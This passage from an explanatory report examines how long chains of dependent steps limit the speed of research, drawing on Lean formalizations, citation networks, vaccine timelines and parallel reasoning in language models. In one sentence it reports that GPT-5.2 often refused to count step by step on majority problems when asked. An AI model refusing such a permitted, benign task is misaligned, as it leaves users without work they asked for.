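| Only in the statement | 8.1% |
| In both | 48.0% |

Dependencies that occur only in proofs do not delay anyone writing statements. Once the statements are fixed, a large enough team could write all the proofs at the same time, since Lean accepts placeholders for missing proofs. Definitions are an exception, since a proof about an object often needs its full definition, but theorems account for 89% of the dependencies.

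The chain of definitions is most of what remains. For example, nobody can state a theorem about vector spaces in Lean until someone has defined vector spaces. For each ordinary definition, Lean records how many layers of earlier definitions it may have to unfold. In Mathlib, the median is 7 and the maximum is 60. This count is only a rough guide to the chain's length, because Lean doesn't record one for abbreviations and some other kinds of declaration.

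Zhu and colleagues recommend that mathematicians first write a detailed blueprint of the proof. Lean experts then translate the definitions and theorems, leaving placeholders for the proofs, and finally contributors fill in the placeholders. Zhu and colleagues tried a similar method on a version of Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables. The language model GPT-5 Pro drafted the blueprint, and the AI prover Aristotle worked on the placeholders. After some revisions to the blueprint, only three placeholders remained.

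Those three exposed a mistake in the draft, which had used the wrong notion of derivative for functions on an interval. This made some of the lemmas false. Zhu and colleagues corrected the statements and proved the remaining lemmas by hand.

Getting the statements right can therefore involve the same loops as engineering design. When AI agents translated the 14 sections of the first part of Peterfalvi's book for Nie and colleagues, an AI reviewer sent 11 of them back at least once. No section needed more than four rounds, but each round had to wait for the previous review. Mistakes can also surface much later. One translated theorem included its conclusion among its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. The agents noticed only when they tried to use the theorem to prove another one.

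We can learn little about the span of discovery from the finished graph, because a search has different tasks and different arrows. In the prover that Nie and colleagues built, one agent tries to prove a theorem directly. If this is too hard, a second agent proposes simpler lemmas that would help, and the first agent tries to prove those. If a lemma looks unprovable, the agents abandon it and try a different one. The theorem depends on the lemma in the finished proof, but the agents thought of the lemma only after they had failed to prove the theorem, so the arrow points the other way in the search. The search also includes time spent on abandoned lemmas, which need not appear in the finished graph.

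Even with a published proof to follow, the agents did not know all the tasks at the start. They began with three books and followed the references to another 12 sources, which supplied about two thirds of the 1,037 pages they consulted. When a proof depended on a result from a new source, the agents had to stop work on that proof until they had formalized the result.

The first proof of the classification took several decades, and one gap remained open for more than 20 years after mathematicians announced the result. Formalizing major parts of the proof took about seven months, and checking the code takes a tiny fraction of that. The finished graph has the same depth for all three jobs, so depth cannot explain why they take such different times.

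### Changing the depth without changing the mathematics

The depth of a proof depends on how finely its authors divide it. Splitting one declaration on the longest chain into ten lemmas, each using the one before, makes the chain nine declarations longer, while writing the whole argument as a single declaration removes those steps from the graph. Splitting every declaration on the longest Bender–Suzuki chain in two would reduce the parallelism from 66 to about 34 without changing the mathematics (this text's own arithmetic).

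Two formalizations of the Feit–Thompson theorem show how much authors can differ. A team led by Georges Gonthier completed one in 2012, after six years, in the proof language now called Rocq. The other, by Nie and colleagues, is in Lean and follows the same two books. For one section of Peterfalvi's book, the Lean version has 80 times as many declarations as the Rocq version, but for five other sections of the two books it has fewer. Nie and colleagues point out that the number of helper lemmas depends on how their agents happen to split up the proofs.

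Many declarations in the Lean version only extract an assumption from a larger bundle or convert a result from one notation to another. This may partly explain why a single theorem in the project has greater depth than all of Mathlib.

A library's conventions also affect the graph. Lean inserts 74.2% of Mathlib's dependencies automatically. The most widely used declaration, on which 89,936 others depend, interprets numerals such as 0 and 2. Mathlib also has a program that turns theorems about multiplication into matching theorems about addition. The originals and their copies make up about 12% of the library. The copies increase the number of tasks but hardly increase the depth, so they make the parallelism look higher than it is for the mathematics that people have to work out.

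Counting every declaration as one step also ignores large differences in how long each takes to prove. In a timed comparison of parallel and sequential proving in the same project, single runs of the prover lasted between about eight minutes and 7.6 hours. If declarations varied as much, a chain of 459 eight-minute declarations would take about 60 hours, as would a chain of eight 7.6-hour ones (own calculation). The critical path could then be a short chain that hardly shows up in a graph of depths.

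Finally, a library normally records only one proof of each theorem. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of "A and B and C". One can prove it by combining either A with B or B with C first, but the dependency graph records only one of these routes. The choice can matter much more in a long proof. At one point, the Rocq version of the Feit–Thompson theorem relies on a theorem by Lluís Puig, while the Lean version uses a different theorem by George Glauberman. Neither version may be the shallowest possible, and the balancing method for propositional proofs shows that a proof can sometimes be made far shallower without any new mathematical idea. Like any recorded span, the measured depth is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest possible depth, and it applies to just one way of dividing proofs into declarations.

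### Twenty-two million separate questions

Some mathematical problems have almost no chain of dependent tasks. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe one they chose partly because many people and computers could work on it at the same time. It concerns magmas, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into one. An operation may obey laws, such as the commutative law, under which the order of the two elements does not matter. The project aimed to determine, for every pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, whether each magma that obeys the first must also obey the second.

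This gives 22,028,942 questions, and nobody has to answer one of them before starting on another. The project began in September 2024 and had answered them all, with proofs in Lean, by 14 April 2025.

Contributors needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of the roughly eight million true implications. Most of the others follow by chaining these together. An implication is false if even one magma obeys the first law but not the second, and computers found many such magmas by testing small multiplication tables.

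The longest chains of laws in which each implies the next have length 15, but different people can prove all the implications in such a chain at the same time. Combining the implications in pairs then takes four rounds, so the chain has a depth of about five (this text's own arithmetic).

Automatic checking also removed a common bottleneck. In earlier online collaborations, known as Polymath projects, moderators had to review contributions and fit them together. With millions of results, the moderators' queue would have become the longest chain in the project. In this project, contributors submitted Lean proofs to a shared repository, and the computer verified them.

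The project still took seven months. Most of the questions were easy for a computer, but about two dozen of the false implications needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest was to show that law 1729 does not imply law 817. Finding and formalizing this proof took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The span of the project as people carried it out was at least as long as this one task, even though the graph is almost flat. More contributors could have shortened the span only by dividing up that problem or trying more approaches to it at once.

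The hardest proof also combined many of the methods contributors had used on other implications. If they developed some of those methods while working on easier cases, the hardest proof had to come later. A graph of logical dependencies doesn't show this constraint, because the final proof uses the methods without citing the problems that led to them.

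## Estimating the depth of research programmes from their records

Outside formalized mathematics, hardly anyone keeps a complete record of which results depend on which. The closest substitute is each paper's reference list. Papers normally cite only earlier work, so citations form a graph with almost no loops, and a computer can find its longest path. Researchers have also traced drugs and weapons back to the research behind them, sometimes by searching old files and interviewing the people involved. These studies produce figures such as 104 years of research for one cancer drug, but those figures don't measure span.

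### Main paths and longest paths

In *Connectivity in a Citation Network*, Hummon and Doreian (1989) introduced main path analysis, the best-known way of finding a chain of discoveries in citations. They studied 40 milestones in DNA research from 1820 to 1962 that Isaac Asimov had described in a history of the subject. An earlier team had linked the milestones using the references in the original papers.

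The method gives each link a weight that depends on how many paths run through it. In a common version,

weight of the link from u to v = (number of paths from the start to u) × (number of paths from v to the end)

If two paths lead to paper u and two lead onwards from paper v, four paths use the link between them. Hummon and Doreian used similar weights. They started from Friedrich Miescher's 1871 paper on nucleic acid and always followed the link with the highest weight. Their main path contains ten papers, including Watson and Crick's of 1953, and ends with Nirenberg and Matthaei's work on the genetic code in 1961–62. Following the highest weights need not produce the longest path, and this main path has nine links while the longest path in the network has ten.

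Ho, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of technology emergence in innovation networks*, looked for the longest paths instead, in the research behind eight vaccines. For each vaccine they started with the document that approved it and followed references backwards for three rounds, through clinical trials, patents and papers. They then gave every document v a criticality:

c(v) = H − h(v) − d(v)

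Here H is the number of links in the longest path, h(v) is the number in the longest path from the approval back to v, and d(v) is the number in the longest path from v back to the earliest documents. A document with zero criticality lies on a longest path. If every link takes one unit of time, criticality is the same as slack in the seven-task project.

*Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) describes the citation network behind Zabdeno, an Ebola vaccine. The network has 153,448 documents and about a million citations, but only 201 documents lie on at least one longest path. A path passes through each document at most once, so a longest path contains at most 201 documents. If every document were an equal task and every citation a dependency, the parallelism would be at least 153,448/201, or about 763 (this report's calculation).

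The shortest path would be useless for this purpose. The search stopped after three rounds, so no document in the network is more than about three citations from the approval by the shortest path. *Longest Path in the Price Model* (2019), by Evans, Calmon and Vasiliauskaite, gives a simpler example. It cites a paper by Derek de Solla Price directly, so the shortest path between the two has one link, no matter how many papers in between built on Price's.

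Researchers know how the longest path grows with the size of a literature only in simple models. In one model, Price and Evans scattered points at random in a square and linked each point to nearby ones that were further along both axes. With 1,000 points the longest path had about 60 links, and with 100,000 it had 622. This is close to the theoretical value of 2√N for N points, so a network a hundred times as large has a longest path ten times as long and ten times the parallelism. In Price's model, each new paper tends to cite papers that already have many citations, and the longest path grows only with the logarithm of the number of papers. The same hundredfold growth would lengthen that path by about two thirds (own calculation). The length of a citation path therefore depends on how people choose their references as well as on how discoveries build on one another.

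The choice of path also matters. Price and Evans compared several kinds of path in 22 networks of papers, patents, court rulings and software. For Zabdeno, only 30% of the documents on the standard main path lie on any longest path, while for the shingles vaccine Shingrix all of them do. They recommend looking at every document with zero criticality rather than relying on a single path.

### Citations that are not dependencies

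Ho and colleagues treat the longest citation path as equivalent to the critical path of a schedule. The two are not equivalent, because some citations are not dependencies, some dependencies are not cited, and some steps take longer than others.

Authors cite papers for many reasons besides having needed them. Hummon and Doreian mention self-citation, criticism, window dressing and flattery. Authors also copy references from other papers. *Order in Innovation* (Ho, Price and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and fuller version of the vaccine study, cites research suggesting that copying may account for over 70% of the references in journal articles.

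Transitive reduction is one way to remove superfluous citations. If paper A cites B and C, and B also cites C, the method deletes the link from A to C, as *Transitive Reduction of Citation Networks* (2013) explains. Any influence of C on A could have come through B. *Time and Citation Networks* (2015) reports that this deletes about 80% of the links between academic papers. But it cannot improve an estimate of depth, because it keeps every link on a longest path, including any doubtful citations. The links it deletes, like the redundant imports in Mathlib, were never part of a longest path.

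Even a few links that are not dependencies can matter. Suppose ten of the 100 links in a path are not dependencies. Removing them leaves 11 pieces averaging about eight links each. The longest chain of real dependencies may take another route through the network, but it could be far shorter than 100 links.

Ho and colleagues list four clinical trials on the path to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, but two of these were first registered in 2021, and one of the two tested the vaccine in children. US regulators had authorized the vaccine for adults in December 2020, so that decision cannot have depended on either trial.

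The same problem appears in the dates. Along the longest paths for Imvanex, a smallpox vaccine, the time per step ranged from 50 to 1,300 days among the early papers and from minus 300 to 300 days among patents and trials. Negative times can arise because a patent application takes years, and applicants can add references to papers published after they first filed.

To check their method, Ho and colleagues used 352 documents cited in three reviews of mRNA vaccines. In the Pfizer/BioNTech network, these documents had a median criticality of 0.14, as a fraction of the longest path, compared with 0.50 for the others. The lower median means that the longest paths run close to work that experts consider important. But the test gives no evidence that each paper on a path needed the one before it.

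### Dependencies without a citation

No chain of citations connects Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity in the 1860s to Watson and Crick's paper, or to anything else in the main part of the DNA network. By the 1950s, biologists knew Mendel's results so well that they didn't need to cite them.

Authors also leave out instruments, unpublished failed experiments and methods they learned from colleagues. A single missing link can halve the apparent depth. If the first paper of one 20-link chain relied on the last paper of another 20-link chain without citing it, the real chain has 41 links, but the longest recorded chain has 20.

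The way researchers build a network can hide further steps. The vaccine networks leave out anything more than three rounds of references away. In the DNA network, a link can stand for two citations in a row, because the earlier team also connected milestones through papers that were not milestones.

*Citation Analysis as a Method of Historical Research into Science* describes a test of this network. Eugene Garfield's team drew one diagram from Asimov's account and another from the references, then compared them. The two largely agreed, but the references revealed gaps in Asimov's account. Each record misses some dependencies found in the other, so an estimate of depth should use both.

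### Tracing outcomes back to their sources

The US Department of Defense wanted to know whether the research it paid for had improved its weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists analysed 20 recent weapon systems and other equipment to find technology that earlier systems had lacked. They traced each new feature back to "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. Each team had about three months per system, and the study counted only contributions made after the Second World War.

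TRACES, a study for the National Science Foundation, followed in 1968. It went further back and covered five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. It classified each event as research without a practical aim, research with one, or development. About 70% were in the first group.

Williams, Lotia and colleagues (2015) automated the search in *From Scientific Discovery to Cures*. They studied ipilimumab, a cancer drug that removes a restraint on the immune system, and ivacaftor, the first drug to target the cause of cystic fibrosis. A program collected the references in each drug's clinical trials and application for approval, then followed citations back for two more rounds.

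| Outcome | What the researchers counted | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weapon systems (Hindsight) | 710 events | about 9 years from directed basic research to use; 20 or more for some undirected research |
| Five civilian innovations (TRACES) | 341 events | research without a practical aim peaked 20–30 years before the innovation |
| Ipilimumab | 7,067 scientists, 5,666 affiliations | 104 years |
| Ivacaftor | 2,857 scientists, 2,516 affiliations | 59 years |

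Williams and colleagues also identified the most influential contributors. For ipilimumab, these were 15 scientists associated with 433 articles over 46 years, and for ivacaftor, 33 scientists associated with 355 articles over 47 years.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES about the value of basic research comes from how far back each study looked. If the most important research comes 20 to 30 years before an innovation, a study of weapons from the 1950s and 1960s that ignores everything before 1945 will miss a lot of it.

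None of the counts in the table measures depth. The 710 events could form hundreds of short chains or a few long ones. The count of 7,067 scientists indicates how much work went into ipilimumab, but not how much of it had to happen in order. The 104 years are the time between the oldest and newest work in the network, so adding a reference to an even older paper would increase the figure without adding a step anyone had to wait for.

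### Waiting between discoveries

The time between two discoveries includes both the work on the second and any period when nobody was working on it. Only the work belongs in the span. On the main path for DNA, the gaps are very uneven:

| Link | Years between papers |
|---|---|
| Miescher (1871) to Kossel (1886) | 15 |
| Kossel to Levene (1929) | 43 |
| Levene to Avery, MacLeod and McCarty (1944) | 15 |
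| The remaining six links, to Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) | 17 in total |

The last six links took just under three years each. At that rate, all nine would have taken about 26 years instead of 90 (this text's own arithmetic). The real span was probably between these figures. Neglect caused some of the early gaps, but later researchers also had better instruments, and the network does not show how long those took to develop.

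Mendel's work is a clearer case of neglect. He published it in 1866, but few people noticed it until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently reached similar results. This overlap also suggests duplicated effort. Anyone with a garden could have continued the experiments in 1867, so the 34 years add almost nothing to the span.

Research can be delayed by a lack of money or a lack of reason to continue. According to the Hindsight report, more than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Some earlier knowledge may have gone unused until someone needed it. TRACES found that innovations took an average of nine years to go from conception to first demonstration, while the research behind them was decades old.

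### Steps that people cannot hurry

Some steps take a long time even if the team starts at once and has all the money it needs. In a trial with five years of follow-up, enrolling more patients makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner.

It is different if the trial ends after a certain number of illnesses. The expected wait is then roughly

(number of cases needed)/(number of participants × rate of illness)

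so ten times as many participants reach the target in about a tenth of the time. Two trials that each took a year may therefore contribute very differently to the span of a larger programme.

Organisms also grow at their own pace. To move a gene from one strain of mice into another, breeders traditionally cross the animals for about ten generations. At three months per generation, this takes two and a half years, and hiring more breeders doesn't shorten it. Using DNA tests to choose which animals to breed reduces the number of generations to about five, but each generation still takes three months.

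The time needed to build a large instrument is somewhat flexible. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in 1994 and first sent a beam around it in 2008. Three manufacturers made its 1,232 main bending magnets, which could have been ready sooner with more factories and money. The 14 years were the length of one particular construction project, which had its own critical path. Training a language model is another long step that other research may have to wait for.

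### A vaccine in 342 days

The development of COVID-19 vaccines shows how much time a programme can save when money is no longer the main constraint. For Moderna's vaccine, the main dates in 2020 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The genome of the virus becomes public |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose (phase 1) |
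| 29 May | Phase 2 begins |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins, with a target of 30,000 volunteers |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for authorization |
| 18 December | US regulators authorize the vaccine |

Developers normally finish and review one phase before paying for the next. Here, phase 2 began while doctors were still observing the phase 1 volunteers, and phase 3 began while they were still observing both earlier groups. Animal experiments ran alongside the first human trial. Moderna also started making doses for the public before it knew whether the vaccine worked. This was the strategy of starting on a guess, and governments bore much of the risk. If the vaccine had failed, the doses would have been worthless, but waiting for the results would have delayed vaccination by months.

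Recruiting many volunteers shortened the wait for enough of them to fall ill. The main analysis required 151 cases of COVID-19, and the trial had 196 by late November. With 3,000 volunteers instead of 30,000, reaching 151 cases would have taken roughly ten times as long at the same infection rate.

Other steps were not shortened. The second dose came 28 days after the first, and regulators then wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the volunteers. These two waits take about 88 days together, or 70% of the 126 days between the start of phase 3 and the application (this report's calculation). Even if the company had recruited all the volunteers instantly, it could have applied only about 38 days sooner under these rules.

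Most of the graph was already complete in January 2020, so the 342 days from genome to authorization were the time needed for the rest, not the span of the whole research programme. The designers already knew how to stabilize the spike protein of a related coronavirus, how to modify RNA to provoke a weaker immune reaction, and how to deliver it in tiny droplets of fat. The longest paths that Ho and colleagues found go back through studies of RNA from the 1980s.

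### A procedure for estimating the span

Citations and histories provide candidate links for the chain, and someone who understands the subject then has to judge each one. A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the result and the starting point. "From the genome to an authorized vaccine" and "from the discovery of RNA to an authorized vaccine" have very different answers.
2. List the earlier results it used. Begin with citations and reviews, then ask participants about instruments, unpublished work and informative failures.
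3. For each pair, ask whether people could have started the later work without the earlier result. Keep the arrow if they could not. If they needed only part of the result, or could have guessed it, split the earlier task or mark the arrow as doubtful.
4. Give each task a short and a long duration. The short one assumes that a capable team starts immediately with enough money. The long one is the time people actually worked on it, without the years when nobody did. Note any part that more people or faster workers could not shorten.
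5. Calculate the longest chain twice, once with short durations and only the firm arrows, and once with long durations and the doubtful arrows included. Report both figures.

Take a hypothetical drug, approved in 2020, whose history began with work on a protein in 1980:

| Result | Published | Had to wait for | Short duration (years) | Long duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein identified | 1985 | nothing | 2 | 5 |
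| Imaging method | 1992 | perhaps the protein | 3 | 6 |
| Mice without the protein | 1998 | the protein | 2 | 3 |
| Structure of the protein | 2001 | the protein, the imaging method | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate drug | 2010 | the structure | 3 | 5 |
| Clinical trial | 2020 | the candidate drug, the mice | 4 | 6 |

With the short durations and only the firm arrows, the longest chain runs through the imaging method, the structure, the candidate drug and the trial, and takes 3 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12 years. With the long durations and the doubtful arrow, which makes the imaging method wait for the protein, the chain takes 5 + 6 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 26 years. The estimated depth is therefore 12 to 26 years, compared with the 40 years that passed. The doubtful arrow adds five of the 26 years, because without it the work on the protein and the imaging method could have overlapped.

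Suppose the trial includes three years of follow-up. If people did everything else ten times as fast, the range would fall to between 3.9 and 5.3 years, most of which is follow-up. An estimate of the span is much more useful if it separates the follow-up from the other work.

Two people who know the field should make the estimate separately. If one estimates 12 years and the other 30, that difference is a better guide to the uncertainty than the range either person gives.

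### Hindsight and future programmes

Knowing the outcome tends to make the estimate of depth too low. In 1987, researchers may have had twenty proteins to choose from and no reason to prefer the one whose structure later led to a drug. Once everybody knows about the drug, it seems obvious that someone should have determined that structure then. An earlier result that only helped researchers choose their question looks dispensable afterwards, although nobody would have started the later work without it. Histories also tend to omit failures, including some that were necessary because they ruled out the alternatives.

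The record can also overstate the depth because, as with any recorded graph, the historical route may not be the shortest. A better idea might have made the imaging method unnecessary.

The choice of cases adds another bias. Hindsight, TRACES and the studies of vaccines and drugs all started from successes, so they are more likely to include programmes that reached a result after an unusually short chain than programmes still unfinished after 50 years.

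Nobody can draw the complete graph of a future programme, because the results of early tasks determine what the later ones are. In 1980 the researchers in the example could have listed "identify the protein" as a task, but not "remove this gene from mice" or "find a drug that fits this structure". A planner can estimate the next few steps and any follow-up that regulators are sure to require. For the rest, the best available guide is the range of spans in similar past programmes, including unsuccessful ones.

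## Serial steps when a language model reasons or is trained

AI research relies on language models working through problems and on the training of those models. Both computations contain a long chain of steps that have to happen in order. The program fixes which steps depend on which, so we can count them and don't have to reconstruct the dependencies from incomplete records, as historians of science do.

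### One token after another

A language model writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. To choose a token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each using the output of the one before. The new token then becomes part of the text, and the model starts on the next one. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

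The model can process all the tokens of a question at the same time, because they already exist. It writes its own tokens one at a time, because each depends on all the earlier ones. If every token counts as one task, an ordinary chain of thought of 20,000 tokens has work and span of 20,000, and therefore a parallelism of 1.

A model can reduce the span by splitting its reasoning into independent branches. Suppose it writes 2,000 tokens, then three branches of 3,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens at the same time, and then 1,000 tokens to combine the results. The work is the total number of tokens, 17,000. The span is the longest chain of dependent tokens, 2,000 + 6,000 + 1,000 = 9,000, so the parallelism is about 1.9.

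Later tokens take more computation than earlier ones, because the model has more preceding text to process. A smaller model can predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. When several predictions are correct, those tokens take about as long as one normally would.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

A language model has the same number of layers to process a question before it chooses a token, however long the question is. Theorists have proved that in one pass it can therefore compute only what circuits of fixed depth can compute. The exact class of circuits depends on how precisely the model stores numbers, but both classes they consider lie within NC, the class of highly parallel problems. If P-complete problems are inherently sequential, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve them at every size without writing down intermediate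 steps.

Writing steps down helps because every new token allows another pass through the layers. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier proofs about this. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in t steps, a model can solve it with at most t written tokens. But if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input size, the model can still do no more than a circuit of fixed depth.

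In February 2026 Tomlinson and colleagues added lower bounds for three particular problems:

| Problem | Question | Tokens needed, at least in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Does a string of n zeros and ones contain more ones than zeros? | n |
| Triplet matching | In a list of n numbers, do any two add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number? | n |
| Graph reachability | In a network with m arrows, can one point be reached from another? | m |

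The proofs use a formal model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. If the text is split in two at any point, the next token can depend on the earlier part only through an *a*-bit summary of it and *b* of its tokens. The choice of those tokens can depend on the later part. The values of *a* and *b* are the same for texts of any length.

An *a*-bit summary can take only 2ᵃ values, so among more than 2ᵃ earlier parts, at least two must have the same summary. Tomlinson and colleagues construct earlier parts that share many decoy tokens, placed so that the model always selects them. The model then has the same information about two inputs that need different answers. With enough decoys, this remains true at every step, so the model writes the same reasoning for both and gets one wrong. It can avoid this only if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion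 to the input's length.

Some problems that are too hard for a single pass need far fewer tokens than their input contains. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of the entry to read next. Following k pointers takes only k tokens, even if the list is much longer.

These bounds depend on the formal model. If the summary could grow with the logarithm of the input size, it could contain the number of ones, and majority would need no written reasoning. For a string of a million digits, 20 bits would be enough, far fewer than a real model can store. Deciding whether the number of ones is odd takes a single pass in this formal model, but it takes a number of tokens proportional to n in another, where each part of the attention mechanism looks at just one earlier token. None of these bounds applies to a model that can run a short program to count the ones.

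The proofs also count tokens in a single chain, so they do not show how long the longest path must be for a model that can branch. Branches could count the ones in small groups and then add the counts in pairs. Pointer chasing can be shortened in a similar way. In the first round, a separate branch for each entry works out where two pointers lead from it. The next round can use those results to work out where four lead, so ten rounds cover 1,024 pointers. Every round must produce a result for every entry, which is far more work than following one path.

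Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 500 examples of each problem at each of six sizes, from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as the size grew. With reasoning, it was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at size 101, but got only about 75% of the majority questions right.

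These experiments measure how many tokens the models wrote, which may be more than they needed. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for exactly 200 words of written reasoning, the model was still nearly perfect on triplet matching and reachability at size 101. With 50 or 100 words, it did worse as the problems got larger. On majority, it often refused to count step by step. The results agree with the proofs, but testing sizes only up to 101 can't establish how the minimum number of tokens grows with problem size.

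### Training models to branch

Much of an ordinary chain of thought could be written in parallel. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the reasoning steps of nine models as subtasks, which are all needed for the answer, or trials, which explore alternatives. On the first 100 problems of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials made up from 50.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 76.1% (GPT-5.5) of each model's steps. On an easier set of mathematics problems, they made up 37% to 69%.

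These shares are rough, since a language model did the classifying and the commercial models supplied only summaries of their reasoning. The steps may also be less independent than they look. The classifier's instructions treat a step that begins with "Alternatively" or "Wait" as a likely new start, but the model may have thought of that step because the previous attempt failed. If the two attempts had run at the same time, the second could not have used what the model learned from the first.

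Zhang and colleagues trained Parason, a model with eight billion parameters, to divide its reasoning into branches. It writes a short outline for each branch and marks it as a subtask or a trial. Separate workers then write the branches, and the full text of each branch goes back into the main chain. Training rewards correct answers, with a bonus for using branches and for a low ratio of the longest path to the total tokens. Some versions also lose reward if an attempt's longest path is long compared with those of other attempts at the same problem.

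Parason builds on the training data of *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), which trained a model of the same size to write subtasks in parallel and compared it with a sequential model trained on the same problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the parallel model's longest path averaged 13,200 tokens, against 15,100 for the sequential model, a factor of 1.14. Accuracy was almost the same (71.9% against 72.2%). When the speedup is calculated for each problem and then averaged, it is 1.03 on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, and 1.53 on Minerva Math, where many problems contain separate calculations.

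The total number of tokens is available for AIME 2024, another set of 30 competition problems:

| System | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest path | Total/longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential model | 78.3% | 19,400 | 19,400 | 1 |
| ThreadWeaver | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 1.25 |
| ThreadWeaver, other training rule | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 1.61 |
| Parason | 74.2–78.2% | 32,800 | 19,000 | 1.73 |

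Parason's token counts are averages calculated here from figures for three difficulty groups. Its accuracy is given as a range across the versions trained with rewards.

The last column is the parallelism of what each system wrote. This is not the speedup over a sequential model, because a system that branches may write more in total. Parason's headline acceleration of about 1.7 is this ratio, but its longest path on AIME 2024 is barely shorter than that of the sequential model in Lian and colleagues' study. The ratio can be misleading because a model can always increase it by writing more tokens off the longest path. In the third row, a different way of scaling the rewards raised the ratio to 1.61, but the longest path became longer and the accuracy fell.

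Averaged over four benchmarks, the sequential model scored 81.1% with a path of 16,250 tokens. The most accurate version of Parason scored 84.7% with a path of 14,500 tokens, and the version with the shortest path scored 83.8% with 12,100. Parason's path is therefore shorter by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 (calculated here from these figures). The comparison is indirect because the two teams trained and tested their models separately.

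Multiverse, an earlier system from 2025, has 32 billion parameters but a lower parallelism. Zhang and colleagues report that it averages 63.8% accuracy on three benchmarks, with a longest path of 10,300 tokens and a parallelism of 1.16, which implies a total of about 11,900 tokens. They do not report its running time.

### Whether the time falls as much as the token path

For Parason, the time fell by less than the token ratio suggests:

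| AIME 2024 problems | Total tokens | Longest path | Token ratio | Sequential time (s) | Parallel time (s) | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 easy | 21,300 | 12,500 | 1.70 | 304 | 188 | 1.62 |
| 11 medium | 36,800 | 21,200 | 1.74 | 465 | 336 | 1.38 |
| 6 hard | 50,300 | 29,000 | 1.73 | 716 | 487 | 1.47 |

If the sequential times are for writing the same tokens one after another, each token took 13 to 14 milliseconds. Each token on the longest path took 15 to 17 milliseconds in parallel (this text's arithmetic). Starting the branches and reading their results back in takes time, and several branches may compete for the same processor.

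Lian and colleagues timed ThreadWeaver on 50 problems from the MATH500 benchmark. Four processors took an average of 142 seconds per problem, compared with 162 seconds for one processor running the model sequentially, a speedup of 1.14. They attribute the gap between this and the token speedup of 1.23 to overheads. But 1.23 is an average of the ratios for individual problems. Dividing the average path lengths for the whole benchmark, 7,200 and 6,400 tokens, gives 1.13, so the time may have fallen as much as the path length.

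Extra processors would not have helped much in either case, because both systems' solutions have low parallelism. Parason also loses part of the advantage of trials, because it waits for the longest branch instead of stopping at the first success, and it keeps the text of every branch.

If the longest path cannot be shortened, the only way to reduce the minimum time is to run its steps faster. At 14 milliseconds per token, a path of a million tokens takes nearly four hours, no matter how many processors are used (this report's own calculation).

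### Why each training update waits for the last

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the training text. For each update, the computer takes a batch of text and calculates how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. These rates of change form the gradient. The update moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and the computer has to calculate a new gradient for the new parameters.

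Different processors can handle different parts of a batch, so much of the work within each update can be done in parallel, but the updates must happen one after another. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which allows a larger step, so the model may need fewer updates. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) works out how far larger batches can reduce the number of updates.

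With a step of size ε and a batch of B examples, the average reduction in the loss is approximately

aε − (c + s/B) × ε²/2

Here a is the squared length of the exact gradient, c measures how quickly the slope changes along it, and s measures the harm done by the random differences between examples. Averaging over B examples divides that harm by B. The best step size is a/(c + s/B), and it reduces the loss by

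a²/(2 × (c + s/B))

An infinitely large batch would reduce it by a²/(2c), which is larger by a factor of 1 + (s/c)/B. McCandlish and colleagues call the ratio s/c the gradient noise scale.

Let N be the number of updates needed to reach a certain loss, N_min the number needed with an infinitely large batch, and K the average noise scale over the run. Then

N = N_min × (1 + K/B)

The number of examples is E = B × N = N_min × (B + K). For very small batches this approaches its minimum, E_min = N_min × K. Dividing N and E by their minimums gives N/N_min − 1 = K/B and E/E_min − 1 = B/K, and multiplying these two gives

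(N/N_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/N_min, which equals K. A run with this batch size needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data.

The first equation can also be written N = E_min/B + N_min. This has the same form as W/P + S, the looser version of Brent's theorem. The minimum amount of data (E_min) corresponds to the work, the batch size (B) to the number of workers, and the minimum number of updates (N_min) to the span. Unlike surplus workers in a greedy team, who are idle, surplus examples in a batch use up computation.

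Take a run with E_min = 1 trillion tokens and N_min = 100,000 updates, so that the critical batch size is 10 million tokens:

| Batch (million tokens) | Updates | Data (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 2 |
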